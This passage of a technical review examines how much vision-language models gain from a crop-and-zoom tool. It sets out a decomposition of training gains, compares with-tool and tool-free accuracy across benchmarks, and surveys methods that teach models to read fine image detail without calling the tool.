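A model that scores higher after training with a tool may have learned little about using the tool. Reinforcement learning reinforces everything the model wrote before reaching a right answer, including its description of the image and its reasoning, so practice on thousands of questions about small details can also make it better at reading the whole image. The DeepEyes results suggest this, since a version trained to reason in text alone came within three questions of the version with the zoom tool on V\*.

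To separate the tool's contribution from this general improvement, Ma and colleagues compared accuracy with and without access to the tool at regular intervals during training. They call their method MED (Measure, Explain, Diagnose).

They trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with crop-and-zoom, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which its developers had already trained to use it. Both were trained on the same 14,745 questions, 82% of them from the training sets of Thyme and Mini-o3, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Training changed the language model but not the vision encoder, so any improvement in "seeing" came from better use of the same visual tokens. They tested each model at 21 checkpoints, once before training and then after every 80 of its 1,600 updates. The six benchmarks were V\*, the two versions of HR-Bench, and the easy, medium and hard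 parts of VisualProbe.

### Splitting the improvement in two

Let $Acc_{\mathrm{wo}}(t)$ be the tool-free accuracy at checkpoint $t$ and $Acc_{\mathrm{w}}(t)$ the tool-available accuracy. Their changes since the start of training are

$$f_{\mathrm{wo}}(t) = Acc_{\mathrm{wo}}(t) - Acc_{\mathrm{wo}}(0), \qquad f_{\mathrm{w}}(t) = Acc_{\mathrm{w}}(t) - Acc_{\mathrm{w}}(0)$$

With $G(t) = Acc_{\mathrm{w}}(t) - Acc_{\mathrm{wo}}(t)$ for the gap between the two conditions, subtracting the first change from the second gives

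$$f_{\mathrm{w}}(t) - f_{\mathrm{wo}}(t) = G(t) - G(0)$$

The right-hand side is the tool-induced change, $\Delta_{\mathrm{tool}}(t)$. The improvement with the tool on offer is therefore the improvement without it plus any change in the gap:

$$f_{\mathrm{w}}(t) = f_{\mathrm{wo}}(t) + \Delta_{\mathrm{tool}}(t)$$

Here are the results at the start and end of training, averaged over the six benchmarks. Accuracy is in per cent and the changes are in percentage points.

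| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 48.4 → 63.4 | 53.0 → 69.3 |
| Tool-available accuracy | 41.9 → 65.4 | 61.2 → 74.2 |
| Tool-available change | +23.4 | +13.0 |
| Tool-free change | +15.0 | +16.3 |
| Tool-induced change | +8.4 | −3.3 |

For Qwen2.5-VL, the tool-induced change was 8.4 points, more than a third of the total. Most of it came from removing a handicap, since the untrained model had scored 6.4 points lower with the tool available than without it. After training, the model scored only 2.0 points higher with the tool. Qwen3-VL's benefit from the tool fell from 8.2 points to 4.9. It hadn't become worse at answering with the tool, but its answers without the tool had improved faster.

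To summarise the whole course of training, Ma and colleagues add up the size of each kind of change over all checkpoints and calculate a tool contribution ratio:

$$S_{\mathrm{tool}} = \frac{\int_0^T |\Delta_{\mathrm{tool}}(t)|\,dt}{\int_0^T |f_{\mathrm{wo}}(t)|\,dt + \int_0^T |\Delta_{\mathrm{tool}}(t)|\,dt}$$

They first rescale the curves for each benchmark so that the one with the largest swings doesn't dominate. The ratio was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. The formula uses absolute values, which count declines the same as gains, so these numbers are not the share of the improvement that came from the tool. For Qwen3-VL, the 0.22 mostly measures how much the tool's benefit shrank.

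### Four ways for an answer to change

The same gap can arise from many gains and many harms or from a few of each. Let $F$ be the set of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool and $S$ the set it gets right. With the tool on offer, its accuracy is

$$Acc_{\mathrm{w}} = P(F)\,P(\checkmark \mid F) + P(S)\,P(\checkmark \mid S)$$

where $\checkmark$ is a right answer and $\times$ a wrong one. Tool-free accuracy is simply $P(S)$. Subtracting it, and replacing $P(\checkmark \mid S)$ with $1 - P(\times \mid S)$, leaves

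$$G = P(F)\,P(\checkmark \mid F) - P(S)\,P(\times \mid S)$$

The first product contains all the gains and the second all the harms. In each, the model either called the tool ($c$) or didn't ($\neg c$), which gives four terms:

$$\begin{aligned} G ={}& \underbrace{P(F)P(c \mid F)P(\checkmark \mid c, F)}_{\text{call gain}} + \underbrace{P(F)P(\neg c \mid F)P(\checkmark \mid \neg c, F)}_{\text{schema gain}} \\ &- \underbrace{P(S)P(c \mid S)P(\times \mid c, S)}_{\text{call harm}} - \underbrace{P(S)P(\neg c \mid S)P(\times \mid \neg c, S)}_{\text{schema harm}} \end{aligned}$$

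The schema is the description of the tool in the model's instructions. Adding it changes the input, so an answer can change even if the model never calls the tool. The two schema terms count these cases, but they also include answers so uncertain that any change of wording might flip them.

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions before and after training, with these invented results:

| | Before | After |
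|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 60 | 75 |
| Call gain: wrong before, right after a call | 8 of 20 calls | 6 of 15 calls |
| Schema gain: wrong before, right without a call | 2 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Call harm: right before, wrong after a call | 3 of 20 calls | 1 of 25 calls |
| Schema harm: right before, wrong without a call | 2 of 40 | 1 of 50 |
| Right with the tool available | 65 | 80 |

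"Right before" and "wrong before" refer to the tool-free answer from the same stage of training. The gap is 8 + 2 − 3 − 2 = 5 points before training and 6 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 5 points after it. Accuracy without the tool also improves by the full 15 points, so the tool-induced change is zero.

Each term is a product of three factors, which Ma and colleagues call mass, policy and quality. For call gain, mass is the share of questions the model fails without the tool, policy is how often it calls the tool on those questions, and quality is how often those calls lead to a right answer. In the example, call gain falls from 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.08 to 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.06. It falls because the model fails fewer questions without the tool, even though it calls the tool more often on those questions and the calls succeed at the same rate.

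### Less harm, but little more help

In the real experiments, harm fell steadily in both models. Qwen2.5-VL's call gain rose early and then levelled off, while Qwen3-VL's declined throughout. The next table gives call quality at the start and end of training, in per cent.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls on questions failed without the tool that led to a right answer | 9.7 → 13.2 | 41.1 → 36.6 |
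| Calls on questions solved without the tool that led to a wrong answer | 39.8 → 4.4 | 15.7 → 6.8 |

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL's tool calls turned a right answer into a wrong one about 40% of the time. After training, they hardly ever did, but they still corrected only about one failure in eight.

The constant success rate in the first row could hide an improvement in tool use, because the questions a model still fails without the tool become harder as the model improves. Ma and colleagues therefore also followed the questions that each model had failed before training. On this fixed set, both tool calls and tool-free answers became correct much more often. Calls improved mostly on questions that the model was also learning to answer without the tool, and improved little on those it still failed without it.

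On V\*, HR-Bench 4K and the hard part of VisualProbe, 370 of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool, both before and after training, also stayed wrong when the tool was available. The model made no call on 271 of them. It should have called the tool in 82 of the 100 of these that the team sampled, so missed calls probably account for about 60% of the 370 failures. Calling more often might not fix many of them, though, because in most of the other 99 failures, where the model did call the tool, it cropped the wrong place or answered wrongly from a good crop.

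Two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro reviewed all 269 call gains at the end of training and counted a call as helpful only when the human and AI judgements agreed. The call was helpful by this standard in 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 gains and 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82. In more than a third of Qwen2.5-VL's gains, the crop may not explain why the answer improved.

### Training without the tool

Tool-free accuracy after tool training isn't a pure measure of what the model would have learned anyway, because practising with crops may have taught it to read the whole image better. Ma and colleagues checked this by repeating the training without the tool:

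| Final tool-free accuracy | Trained without the tool | Trained with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8% | 68.1% |

The second column differs slightly from the earlier accuracies, which come from a separate table in the paper. Across the checkpoints, the two versions of each model differed by less than 2 points on average, so practice with the tool had no clear effect on accuracy without it. This fits Kim and colleagues' result for an outcome reward, where allowing the tool during training made a difference of only about one point.

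These runs also show that training with a tool added little for Qwen2.5-VL. It scored 64.4% after training without a tool and 65.4% after training with one, even though the tool was available in the second test. Qwen3-VL's scores were 67.8% and 74.2%, a much larger difference, but that model already benefited from the tool before this training. On V\*, the tool-free versions of AdaTooler-V and AutoTool scored 84.4% and 85.3%, about 5 points below their full methods, so the small difference for Qwen2.5-VL doesn't hold for every training method.

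Ma and colleagues also added 0.1 to the reward when a model called the tool and then answered correctly. With this bonus, Qwen2.5-VL called the tool more often both on questions it failed without the tool and on questions it solved without it, so call gain and call harm both rose. Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool, behaved much the same with and without the bonus.

These results cover one tool, a plain outcome reward and benchmarks that test small details. They are more striking because zooming should help most on such benchmarks. But Qwen2.5-VL's calls had a low success rate, which limits conclusions about models that use a crop well. CounterCredit's first crops raised accuracy on V\* by 6.8 points, while those of a model trained with an outcome reward lowered it by about one point.

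### What the tool's description costs

The tool-available condition gives models both the tool and a description of it in their instructions, while the tool-free condition gives them neither. To measure the effect of the description alone, Ma and colleagues showed the untrained models the description but forbade them to use the tool. The table gives the average accuracy over the six benchmarks.

| | No description | Description, tool forbidden | Tool available |
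|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% |

Describing the tool to Qwen2.5-VL but forbidding its use hurt accuracy almost as much as providing the tool. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on V\* and by 14.2 points on the easy part of VisualProbe.

Ma and colleagues reject the middle column as a baseline because the condition is artificial, even though only the ability to call the tool would then differ between the two conditions. With that baseline, the gain attributed to the tool for Qwen3-VL would be 21 points instead of 8, but 13 of those points would only undo the damage done by forbidding calls. Their objection seems right, since Qwen3-VL had learned to zoom, and offering it the tool while forbidding its use may disrupt an approach it relies on. When the model was free to call the tool, schema gain and schema harm were each only about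 one percentage point, which suggests that the tool's description alone did little damage.

For Qwen2.5-VL, training reduced both schema terms. Part of its apparent progress in tool use therefore came from the tool description interfering less with its answers to questions where it never called the tool.

### Calls on questions that were already solved

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) went beyond visual search, testing Thyme and DeepEyesV2 on 15 benchmarks in four families: natural images, text in images, charts and mathematics. Both models write code to edit images and do calculations. Each answered with its tools and again under instructions to reason in text without writing code.

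The team also trained a Pure-Text Reasoner from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions from DeepEyesV2's training data. A larger Qwen model first rewrote the example solutions to remove the tool calls. The table gives percentage accuracy on eight of the benchmarks. TreeBench tests visual reasoning about natural scenes.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Thyme, tool-free → with tools | DeepEyesV2, tool-free → with tools | Pure-Text Reasoner |
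|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 78.5 | 83.8 → 82.7 | 80.6 → 82.2 | 83.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 71.6 | 78.5 → 77.0 | 74.8 → 76.1 | 77.3 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 67.9 | 72.3 → 72.5 | 71.1 → 72.3 | 72.5 |
| TreeBench | 37.0 | 37.5 → 38.8 | 33.1 → 41.5 | 42.2 |
| ChartQA | 86.2 | 87.2 → 87.7 | 83.3 → 88.1 | 83.4 |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 40.2 | 43.0 → 43.8 | 46.2 → 45.9 | 46.2 |
| MathVerse | 45.6 | 41.6 → 47.3 | 48.6 → 52.2 | 51.6 |
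| WeMath | 34.6 | 37.5 → 37.5 | 43.1 → 37.8 | 46.3 |

Scores varied by up to 1.3 points between repeated tests, and many of the differences between answering with and without tools are about that size. DeepEyesV2 has a few larger gains, but the Pure-Text Reasoner matches it on TreeBench and comes close on MathVerse. On ChartQA, DeepEyesV2 leads by 4.7 points, mainly because training lowered the Pure-Text Reasoner's score below the original model's.

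Thyme gained 5.7 points on MathVerse, which amounts to more than 220 of the benchmark's 3,940 questions, but it called a tool on only 48. Of those 48 answers, 11 changed from wrong to right. Almost all of the gain must therefore come from something other than tool calls, most likely the different instructions, since forbidding code can lower a score even on questions where the model wouldn't have written any.

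Guo and colleagues took the questions on which the models called a tool and compared each answer with the one given without a tool. The table gives percentages of these questions.

| Model and family | Right both times | Wrong both times | Gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, natural images | 59.1 | 24.8 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| DeepEyesV2, text in images | 69.7 | 20.4 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepEyesV2, charts | 68.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
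| DeepEyesV2, mathematics | 39.8 | 37.1 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| DeepEyesV2, all | 52.3 | 29.0 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Thyme, all | 71.3 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The first and last columns of figures add up to the share of calls on questions that the model could already answer, which is 62% for DeepEyesV2 and 75% for Thyme. DeepEyesV2 called a tool on nearly every question, so its figure mostly reflects how many questions it can answer without one. Thyme called a tool on fewer than 3% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 did, yet most of its calls were also on questions it could answer without one.

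Guo and colleagues also stress that 93.2% of the questions DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were also solved by its tool-free version or by the Pure-Text Reasoner. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. This comparison slightly favors answering without tools, because it counts a question as solved if either of two models gets it right. Two independent guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 44% of the time. About 15% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 answered correctly after a tool call were ones its tool-free version got wrong. On TreeBench, the share was 46%.

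The tools changed which questions DeepEyesV2 could answer, but they did as much harm as good overall. Unlike with calls that have no effect, better decisions about when to call could in principle keep some of the gains without the harms.

A Qwen judge model also read the solutions and labelled a call a "genuine contribution" if it produced new, correct information that the model used. The tool-free version had already solved 59.7% of these cases for DeepEyesV2 and 79.4% for Thyme. Some caution is needed with the labels, even though people checked a large sample of them. All 31 of Thyme's calls on V\* received this label, yet only one answer that was wrong without the tool became right, while four that were right became wrong.

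### The call without its result

Guo and colleagues also edited finished solutions before asking for a final answer, either blanking out the result of the model's code or removing the code and keeping the result. With the code alone, DeepEyesV2 scored 83.8% on V\*, compared with 82.2% for the full solution. With the result alone, its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 80.2% on ChartQA and from 52.2% to 40.2% on MathVerse.

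This resembles TextCall, the model that never received its crops, and the same caution applies. Code can contain numbers that the model has already read from a chart, or a formula that sets out the solution, so removing the code removes reasoning as well as the "format" of a call. Thyme's accuracy barely changed in either version, but Thyme made so few calls that editing them could hardly have affected its overall score.

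### What the large laboratories report

These studies used small open models. For stronger models, the evidence is mainly scores with and without tools, which correspond to $G$ at a single checkpoint. These scores show whether a finished model benefits from its tools but can't show how much of its ability came from training with them.

*Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) reports that letting Google's model run code improves its results by 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. The announcement doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative improvement, which would be smaller. The figure covers more than zooming, since the code can also rotate images, draw labels on them and perform calculations. At the time, the model decided when to zoom but often needed an explicit request to rotate an image or calculate, so its benefit from the tool could depend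 on how a test words its questions.

Gemini 3 Flash's 33-point gain from a crop tool on VisualNeedle doesn't contradict this, because an average over ordinary vision benchmarks includes many questions that the tool can't help with.

Tools raise Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on CharXiv's reasoning questions from 80.5% to 89.9%, and Claude Fable 5's from 88.9% to 93.5%. Fable 5, the stronger model, gains about half as many points, but it also starts with little more than half as many errors. In MED's terms, this is the effect of "mass". The net gain equals 48% of the errors Opus 4.8 makes without tools and 41% of those Fable 5 makes. A shrinking gain in percentage points therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become worse at using its tools.

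A laboratory can change what it means by "with tools" from one report to the next. According to *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company added Python image-processing libraries to the cropping tool from earlier tests. It also replaced the model that graded the answers because the old one had made formatting errors. Anthropic retested its earlier models under the new conditions, so the new scores are comparable with each other but not with those it had published before.

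### One untrained model, many scores

Reported gains also depend on the untrained model's score, which varies between papers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on V\*, it ranges from the 71.2% that DeepEyes reports to the 80.6% that Shao and colleagues measured for direct answers. That difference of 18 questions is larger than the differences between most of the methods compared on this benchmark.

Such differences can come from the limit on image size, the instructions, the grading, or offering the untrained model a tool that it can't use. Ma and colleagues measured 78.0% on V\* without the tool and 74.9% with it, and in the tests by Shao and colleagues the tool lowered the score by almost 18 points. If a paper measures improvement from the lower score, its reported gain includes making up this loss. On the easy part of VisualProbe, Ma and colleagues' untrained model scored 39.0% without the tool and 21.3%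 with it, so a trained model that reached 60% would show a gain of 21 or 39 points, depending on which score it was compared with.

The choice of baseline changes how impressive DeepEyes looks on V\*:

| DeepEyes | Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90.1%, from its developers | 71.2%, from the same paper | 18.9 points |
| 90.1%, from its developers | 80.6%, from Shao and colleagues | 9.5 points |
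| 85.6%, from Guo and colleagues | 78.5%, from the same paper | 7.1 points |

The middle row combines results from different tests, which can make a comparison between papers misleading. The other two rows each come from a single paper, but they still differ by a factor of more than two. None of the three rows isolates the tool's contribution. Wang and colleagues tested the trained DeepEyes on the same questions with and without its tool, and it scored 83.3% both times.

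## Can a model be trained to see the detail without the tool?

Training with a tool often improves a model's answers without it, and some teams train specifically for that improvement. They use the tool during training and have the finished model answer directly, so that fewer questions need a call. Ge and colleagues found that most rescued failures weren't caused by a lack of pixels, which suggests that this can work. The detail is often already in the model's input, and the model has to learn to read it.

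### Questions from a crop, answers from the whole image

Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, zoom in only to write the training questions:

1. The large model Qwen3-VL-235B lists the objects in a photograph, and a segmentation program draws a box around each. The team keeps boxes that cover less than 10% of the image.
2. Qwen3-VL-235B receives an enlarged crop of the box and writes questions about it.
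3. Qwen3-VL-235B and a second large model, GLM-4.5V, each answer every question four times from the crop. The team keeps a question only if more than six of the eight answers agree.
4. Software draws the box on the whole image and adds a note to the question that refers to it. Without the box, the answer could change. In one example, the crop showed three tennis balls and the whole photograph showed four.
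5. Qwen3-VL-8B tries each question four times from the marked image, and the team drops those it gets right more than twice.

This produced 74,000 questions without human labels. The student model then learned to answer them from the whole image through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The boxes appear only in training. With 10,000 questions made this way, the trained model averaged 70.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 68.0% when the team left out the boxes and 66.9% when the large model wrote its questions from the whole image.

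The table compares the finished models, called ZwZ, with models that use a tool. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Model | Tool in the test | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 78.5 | 71.6 | 67.9 |
| DeepEyes | Yes | 85.6 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| Mini-o3 | Yes | 88.2 | 77.5 | 73.3 |
| ZwZ-7B | No | 88.5 | 75.4 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 90.1 | 82.3 | 78.0 |
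| ZwZ-8B | No | 91.1 | 84.4 | 82.0 |

ZwZ-7B roughly matches Mini-o3, which starts from the same base model. The ZwZ models also answer about ten times as fast as the models that use tools. ZwZ-8B's lead over Qwen3-VL-8B with a tool is less informative, because only ZwZ-8B had the extra training.

Much of ZwZ-8B's improvement may come from practising on questions about small details, regardless of how the team obtained them. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B without a tool on 55,000 questions from Thyme's training data, its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 66.1%, compared with 68.1% for ZwZ-8B. One of the 11 is ZoomBench, which the team built with nearly the same procedure it used for ZwZ-8B's training data. On the other ten, the averages are 65.4% for the original model, 68.6% for the model trained on Thyme's questions and 69.1% for ZwZ-8B.

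Cropping also remains useful after this training. On ZoomBench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.9% from the whole image and 63.1% from the correct crop alone. ZwZ-8B scored 58.1% and 73.4%, so the gap shrank from 25 points to 15.

### A teacher that sees the crop

An outcome reward tells the student whether its answer was right, but not which part of its reasoning went wrong. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Without Images*, correct the reasoning word by word. Their method, Imagine-OPD, asks the student to describe where it would zoom and what it would see there, without calling a tool. The teacher is an unchanged copy of the same model that also receives the correct crops and the answer. It doesn't write a solution of its own. For each token of the student's text, it computes which tokens it would have considered likely at that point, and training minimises

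$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)\right], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q(k)\log\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}$$

where $y$ is the student's text, $q_t$ the student's probabilities for the token at position $t$, and $p_t$ the teacher's.

Suppose the student is describing the telephone number on the shop sign and gives the next digit a 60% chance of being 7 and a 40% chance of being 1. The teacher, which can read the crop, puts these chances at 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.75, and it falls to 0.04 if the student moves to 20% and 80%.

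The method needs training data with boxes around the evidence. Cai and colleagues used 19,000 questions from the V\* training set, which includes these boxes. The average score on V\*, both versions of HR-Bench and a smaller version of MME-RealWorld rose from 70.4% to 76.7% for Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters and from 72.6% to 77.1% with 8 billion. The trained models ran 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as models that call tools.

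The team varied what the teacher of the smaller model received:

| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| GRPO, no teacher | 83.8 | 79.5 | 74.3 |
| Teacher sees the answer only | 82.2 | 78.5 | 73.3 |
| Teacher sees the correct crops only | 87.4 | 79.8 | 75.4 |
| Teacher sees the answer and crops that the model chose | 86.4 | 79.8 | 75.1 |
| Teacher sees the answer and the correct crops | 88.0 | 83.3 | 78.6 |

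The crops matter more than the answer. On V\*, boxes the model proposed itself worked almost as well as annotated ones, but on HR-Bench most of the gain depended on the annotations. The teacher also had to stay fixed, because accuracy fell to zero on all three benchmarks when the team replaced it with the latest version of the student at every update.

Another team measured smaller gains. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the smaller Imagine-OPD model scored 84.3% on V\*, compared with 81.7% for the original. On HR-Bench, Imagine-OPD scored slightly below the original at both sizes.

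### Taking the tools away step by step

Cui and colleagues start with a model that calls tools and gradually stop running the tools it calls. These are a text reader, a program that turns charts into tables, and an object finder that crops what it finds.

They first tested which of the tools' benefits a model could learn to achieve without them. For questions where a tool could correct the model's answer, they ran the tool again on the shrunken image that the model receives. If the tool still corrected the answer, the shrunken image contained the necessary evidence, and the model could learn to do what the tool did. If it didn't, the tool had supplied information missing from the shrunken image.

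The team then trained one model with tools and one without. At its peak, the tool-trained model could answer 19% of the first kind of question without tools when the other model could not. For the second kind, the figure was about 2%, no more than noise. When the team supplied the images for the second kind at higher resolution, the model learned those questions almost as well as the first kind. The team therefore trains only on questions where the evidence survives at the resolution the model receives, raising the resolution where necessary and dropping the rest.

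Training starts with SFT on 10,000 examples that teach the model to call tools and to predict what they return. During reinforcement learning, the chance that a requested tool actually runs falls steadily from 100% to zero over the first 500 of 600 updates. When it doesn't run, the model has to write the result itself and continue from there. The real tool still runs out of the model's sight, and the reward compares the two results:

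$$R = R_{\mathrm{ans}} + 0.5\,R_{\mathrm{obs}}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{obs}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} \mathrm{sim}(\hat o_t, o_t)$$

$R_{\mathrm{ans}}$ rewards a correct answer, and $M$ is the set of calls that didn't run. $\hat o_t$ is the model's prediction of the tool's output, and $o_t$ is the real output. Each tool has its own measure of similarity. As in Imagine-OPD, a copy of the model that receives the real outputs also corrects the student's text, but only when its own answer is correct.

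The table shows the team's results for models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. "GRPO" is a model trained without tools from the same SFT checkpoint, and the last column gives the best score among five tool-using models.

| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | Tool-to-Self | ZwZ-7B | Best with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 78.5 | 73.3 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 72.5 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
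| HR-Bench 8K | 68.5 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| ChartQA | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.9 | 71.4 | 85.5 |
| OCRBench | 69.7 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 64.6 | 88.2 |

Tool-to-Self improves on the original model throughout and runs 3.6 times as fast as with tools. It leads GRPO by 11.9 points on V\*, partly because GRPO scored below the original model there. ZwZ-7B is better on V\* but much worse than the original on charts and text, so training on details in photographs may weaken other skills. The larger Imagine-OPD model also lost 8 points on ChartQA. Tool-to-Self needs questions with known answers and a reliable program for each skill, but no boxes drawn by people.

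Withdrawing the tools gradually worked better than the alternatives. The full method averaged 74.3% across the perception, reasoning and general benchmarks. Removing all tools at update 250 gave 72.5%, and penalizing tool calls instead of withdrawing the tools gave 71.9%.

The trained model still requests tools after they have stopped running. The reward helps explain this, because a correct answer earns 1.5 times as much after a perfectly predicted tool result as it does when given directly. Disabling the tools and removing their descriptions from the instructions lowered average accuracy by less than 1.6% in relative terms.

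### When the first view lacks the pixels

Better reading can't recover a detail that shrinking has erased. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, test this on photographs of 24 to 108 megapixels. Their benchmark, ViRA-Bench, asks one question about three versions of a photograph that differ only in one small object. In one set, a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. A model solves the set only if it gets all three versions right, which makes guessing much less effective. A model that can't see the object has the same chance of giving a particular answer on every version. Its chances of being right on the three versions therefore add up to at most 1, and its chance of solving the set is at most

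$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = 3.7\%$$

When software shrinks the photograph to 1 megapixel, the object is at most 13 pixels long, less than half the width of a visual token in Qwen3.5. At full size, its shorter side is at least 28 pixels. The zoom tool crops from the full-size original.

Lin and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B with two models trained from it to read fine details without a tool. ZwZ2-9B is a successor to ZwZ. Vision-OPD-9B, much like Imagine-OPD, learned from a teacher that saw the crop. The table gives the percentage of the 762 sets that each model solved without and with the zoom tool, and its accuracy on V\*. These models accept inputs of up to 16.8 megapixels.

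| Model | Sets, 1 megapixel | Sets, largest input | Images zoomed on, 1 megapixel | V\*, largest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.2 → 26.2 | 12.2 → 34.6 | 99.1% | 82.2 → 90.6 |
| ZwZ2-9B | 3.8 → 34.1 | 24.1 → 44.2 | 97.1% | 90.1 → 94.8 |
| Vision-OPD-9B | 5.1 → 5.9 | 20.5 → 20.1 | 4.3% | 94.2 → 92.7 |

On V\*, Vision-OPD doesn't need a tool to beat the original model with one. But on ViRA-Bench at 1 megapixel, it solves hardly more sets than a model that can't see the object, and it zooms on only 4.3% of the images when it has the tool. ZwZ2 also reads images better without a tool than the original model does, but it kept calling the tool, and at 1 megapixel it gained more from it than the original did.

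The variants in ViRA-Bench come from image editing, so the team also photographed 78 sets in which someone swapped a real object between shots. At 1 megapixel, none of the three models solved any of these sets without the tool. With the tool, Qwen3.5 solved 16.7%, ZwZ2 21.8% and Vision-OPD 5.1%.

Direct answers don't always use fewer tokens on such photographs either. At the largest input size, ZwZ2 solved 24.1% of the ViRA-Bench sets without the tool and used about 51,000 tokens per set. With a 1-megapixel view and the tool, it solved 34.1% and used 18,000.

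### How a model can lose the habit of calling

One of these models might stop calling the tool because of how it is trained. When every training rollout is a direct answer, training makes direct answers more likely and gives the model no practice in calling the tool. A teacher that already has the crop could make this worse. It doesn't need a closer look, so a student that copies its probabilities learns to continue as if the evidence were in view. This is harmless if the student can find the evidence in the whole image, but otherwise the student learns to answer with the teacher's confidence without having the evidence the teacher had.

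The choice of training data also hides the problem. Wei and colleagues trained on images at full resolution. Cai and colleagues kept only questions that the smaller Qwen3-VL had answered correctly from the whole image at least twice in four attempts. Cui and colleagues dropped questions if shrinking the image had erased the evidence needed to answer them. These choices are sensible for teaching a model to read, but they leave out the cases where the model should request more pixels.

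ZwZ2 shows that a model can learn to read better and still call the tool. Wei and colleagues propose a future model that answers directly by default and calls tools mainly for information it lacks. Tool-to-Self might lead to such a model, because its model still writes requests. Software could run the tool again whenever the software has shrunk the image, although the team hasn't tested this.

### Training on photographs that require a call

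Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B with the zoom tool, using about 1,700 sets of edited photographs and 2,000 single images. They had removed the sets that the model could already solve without zooming. The reward was for correct answers only, but their method, CrossRPO, gives more weight to an answer that helps to complete a set:

$$A_{v,i} = (1 + 0.5\,w_v)(c_{v,i} - \bar c_{v,-i}), \qquad w_v = \prod_{u \ne v} \hat p_u$$

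Here $c_{v,i}$ is 1 if rollout $i$ on version $v$ is correct and 0 if not, $\bar c_{v,-i}$ is the average of this value over the other rollouts on that version, and $\hat p_u$ is the share of correct rollouts on another version $u$. For single images, $w_v = 0$. Training then divides all the advantages in a batch by the same number.

If the model always answers "smartphone", its rollouts are all right on the smartphone version and all wrong on the other two. All the advantages are then zero, so the guess gets no credit. Ordinary GRPO with all three versions in one group would give each correct guess an advantage of +1.41. If the model instead always recognises the smartphone and the calculator, and one of four rollouts recognises the remote, that rollout gets 1.5 × (1 − 0) = 1.5 before the final division, compared with 1 without the extra weight.

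The table gives the percentage of ViRA-Bench sets solved with the tool and the average number of calls per image.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Sets, 1 megapixel | Sets, largest input | Calls, 1 megapixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 34.6 | 1.8 |
| One version of each set, no extra weight | 40.5 | 58.1 | 1.0 |
| All versions, no extra weight | 41.2 | 58.7 | 1.1 |
| GRPO on each version separately | 50.2 | 59.3 | 2.5 |
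| CrossRPO | 46.9 | 63.3 | 1.1 |

Most of the improvement came from simply training on these photographs. Even with one version of each set and a plain outcome reward, the model zoomed on every test image, whereas the same kind of reward had led Pixel Reasoner to stop calling the tool. Qwen3.5 already used the tool competently, and a direct answer rarely succeeds when the evidence is missing. However, the reward does not discourage needless calls, and ViRA-Bench has few questions that can be answered without the tool.

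CrossRPO led at the largest input size but not at 1 megapixel, where the model trained with GRPO drew smaller boxes and zoomed more often. At low resolution, a tiny object stays tiny in the crop if the box is large. In a separate test on photographed sets, doubling the area of another trained model's boxes at 1 megapixel lowered the share of sets it solved from 52.6% to 44.5%, even though the boxes still contained the object.
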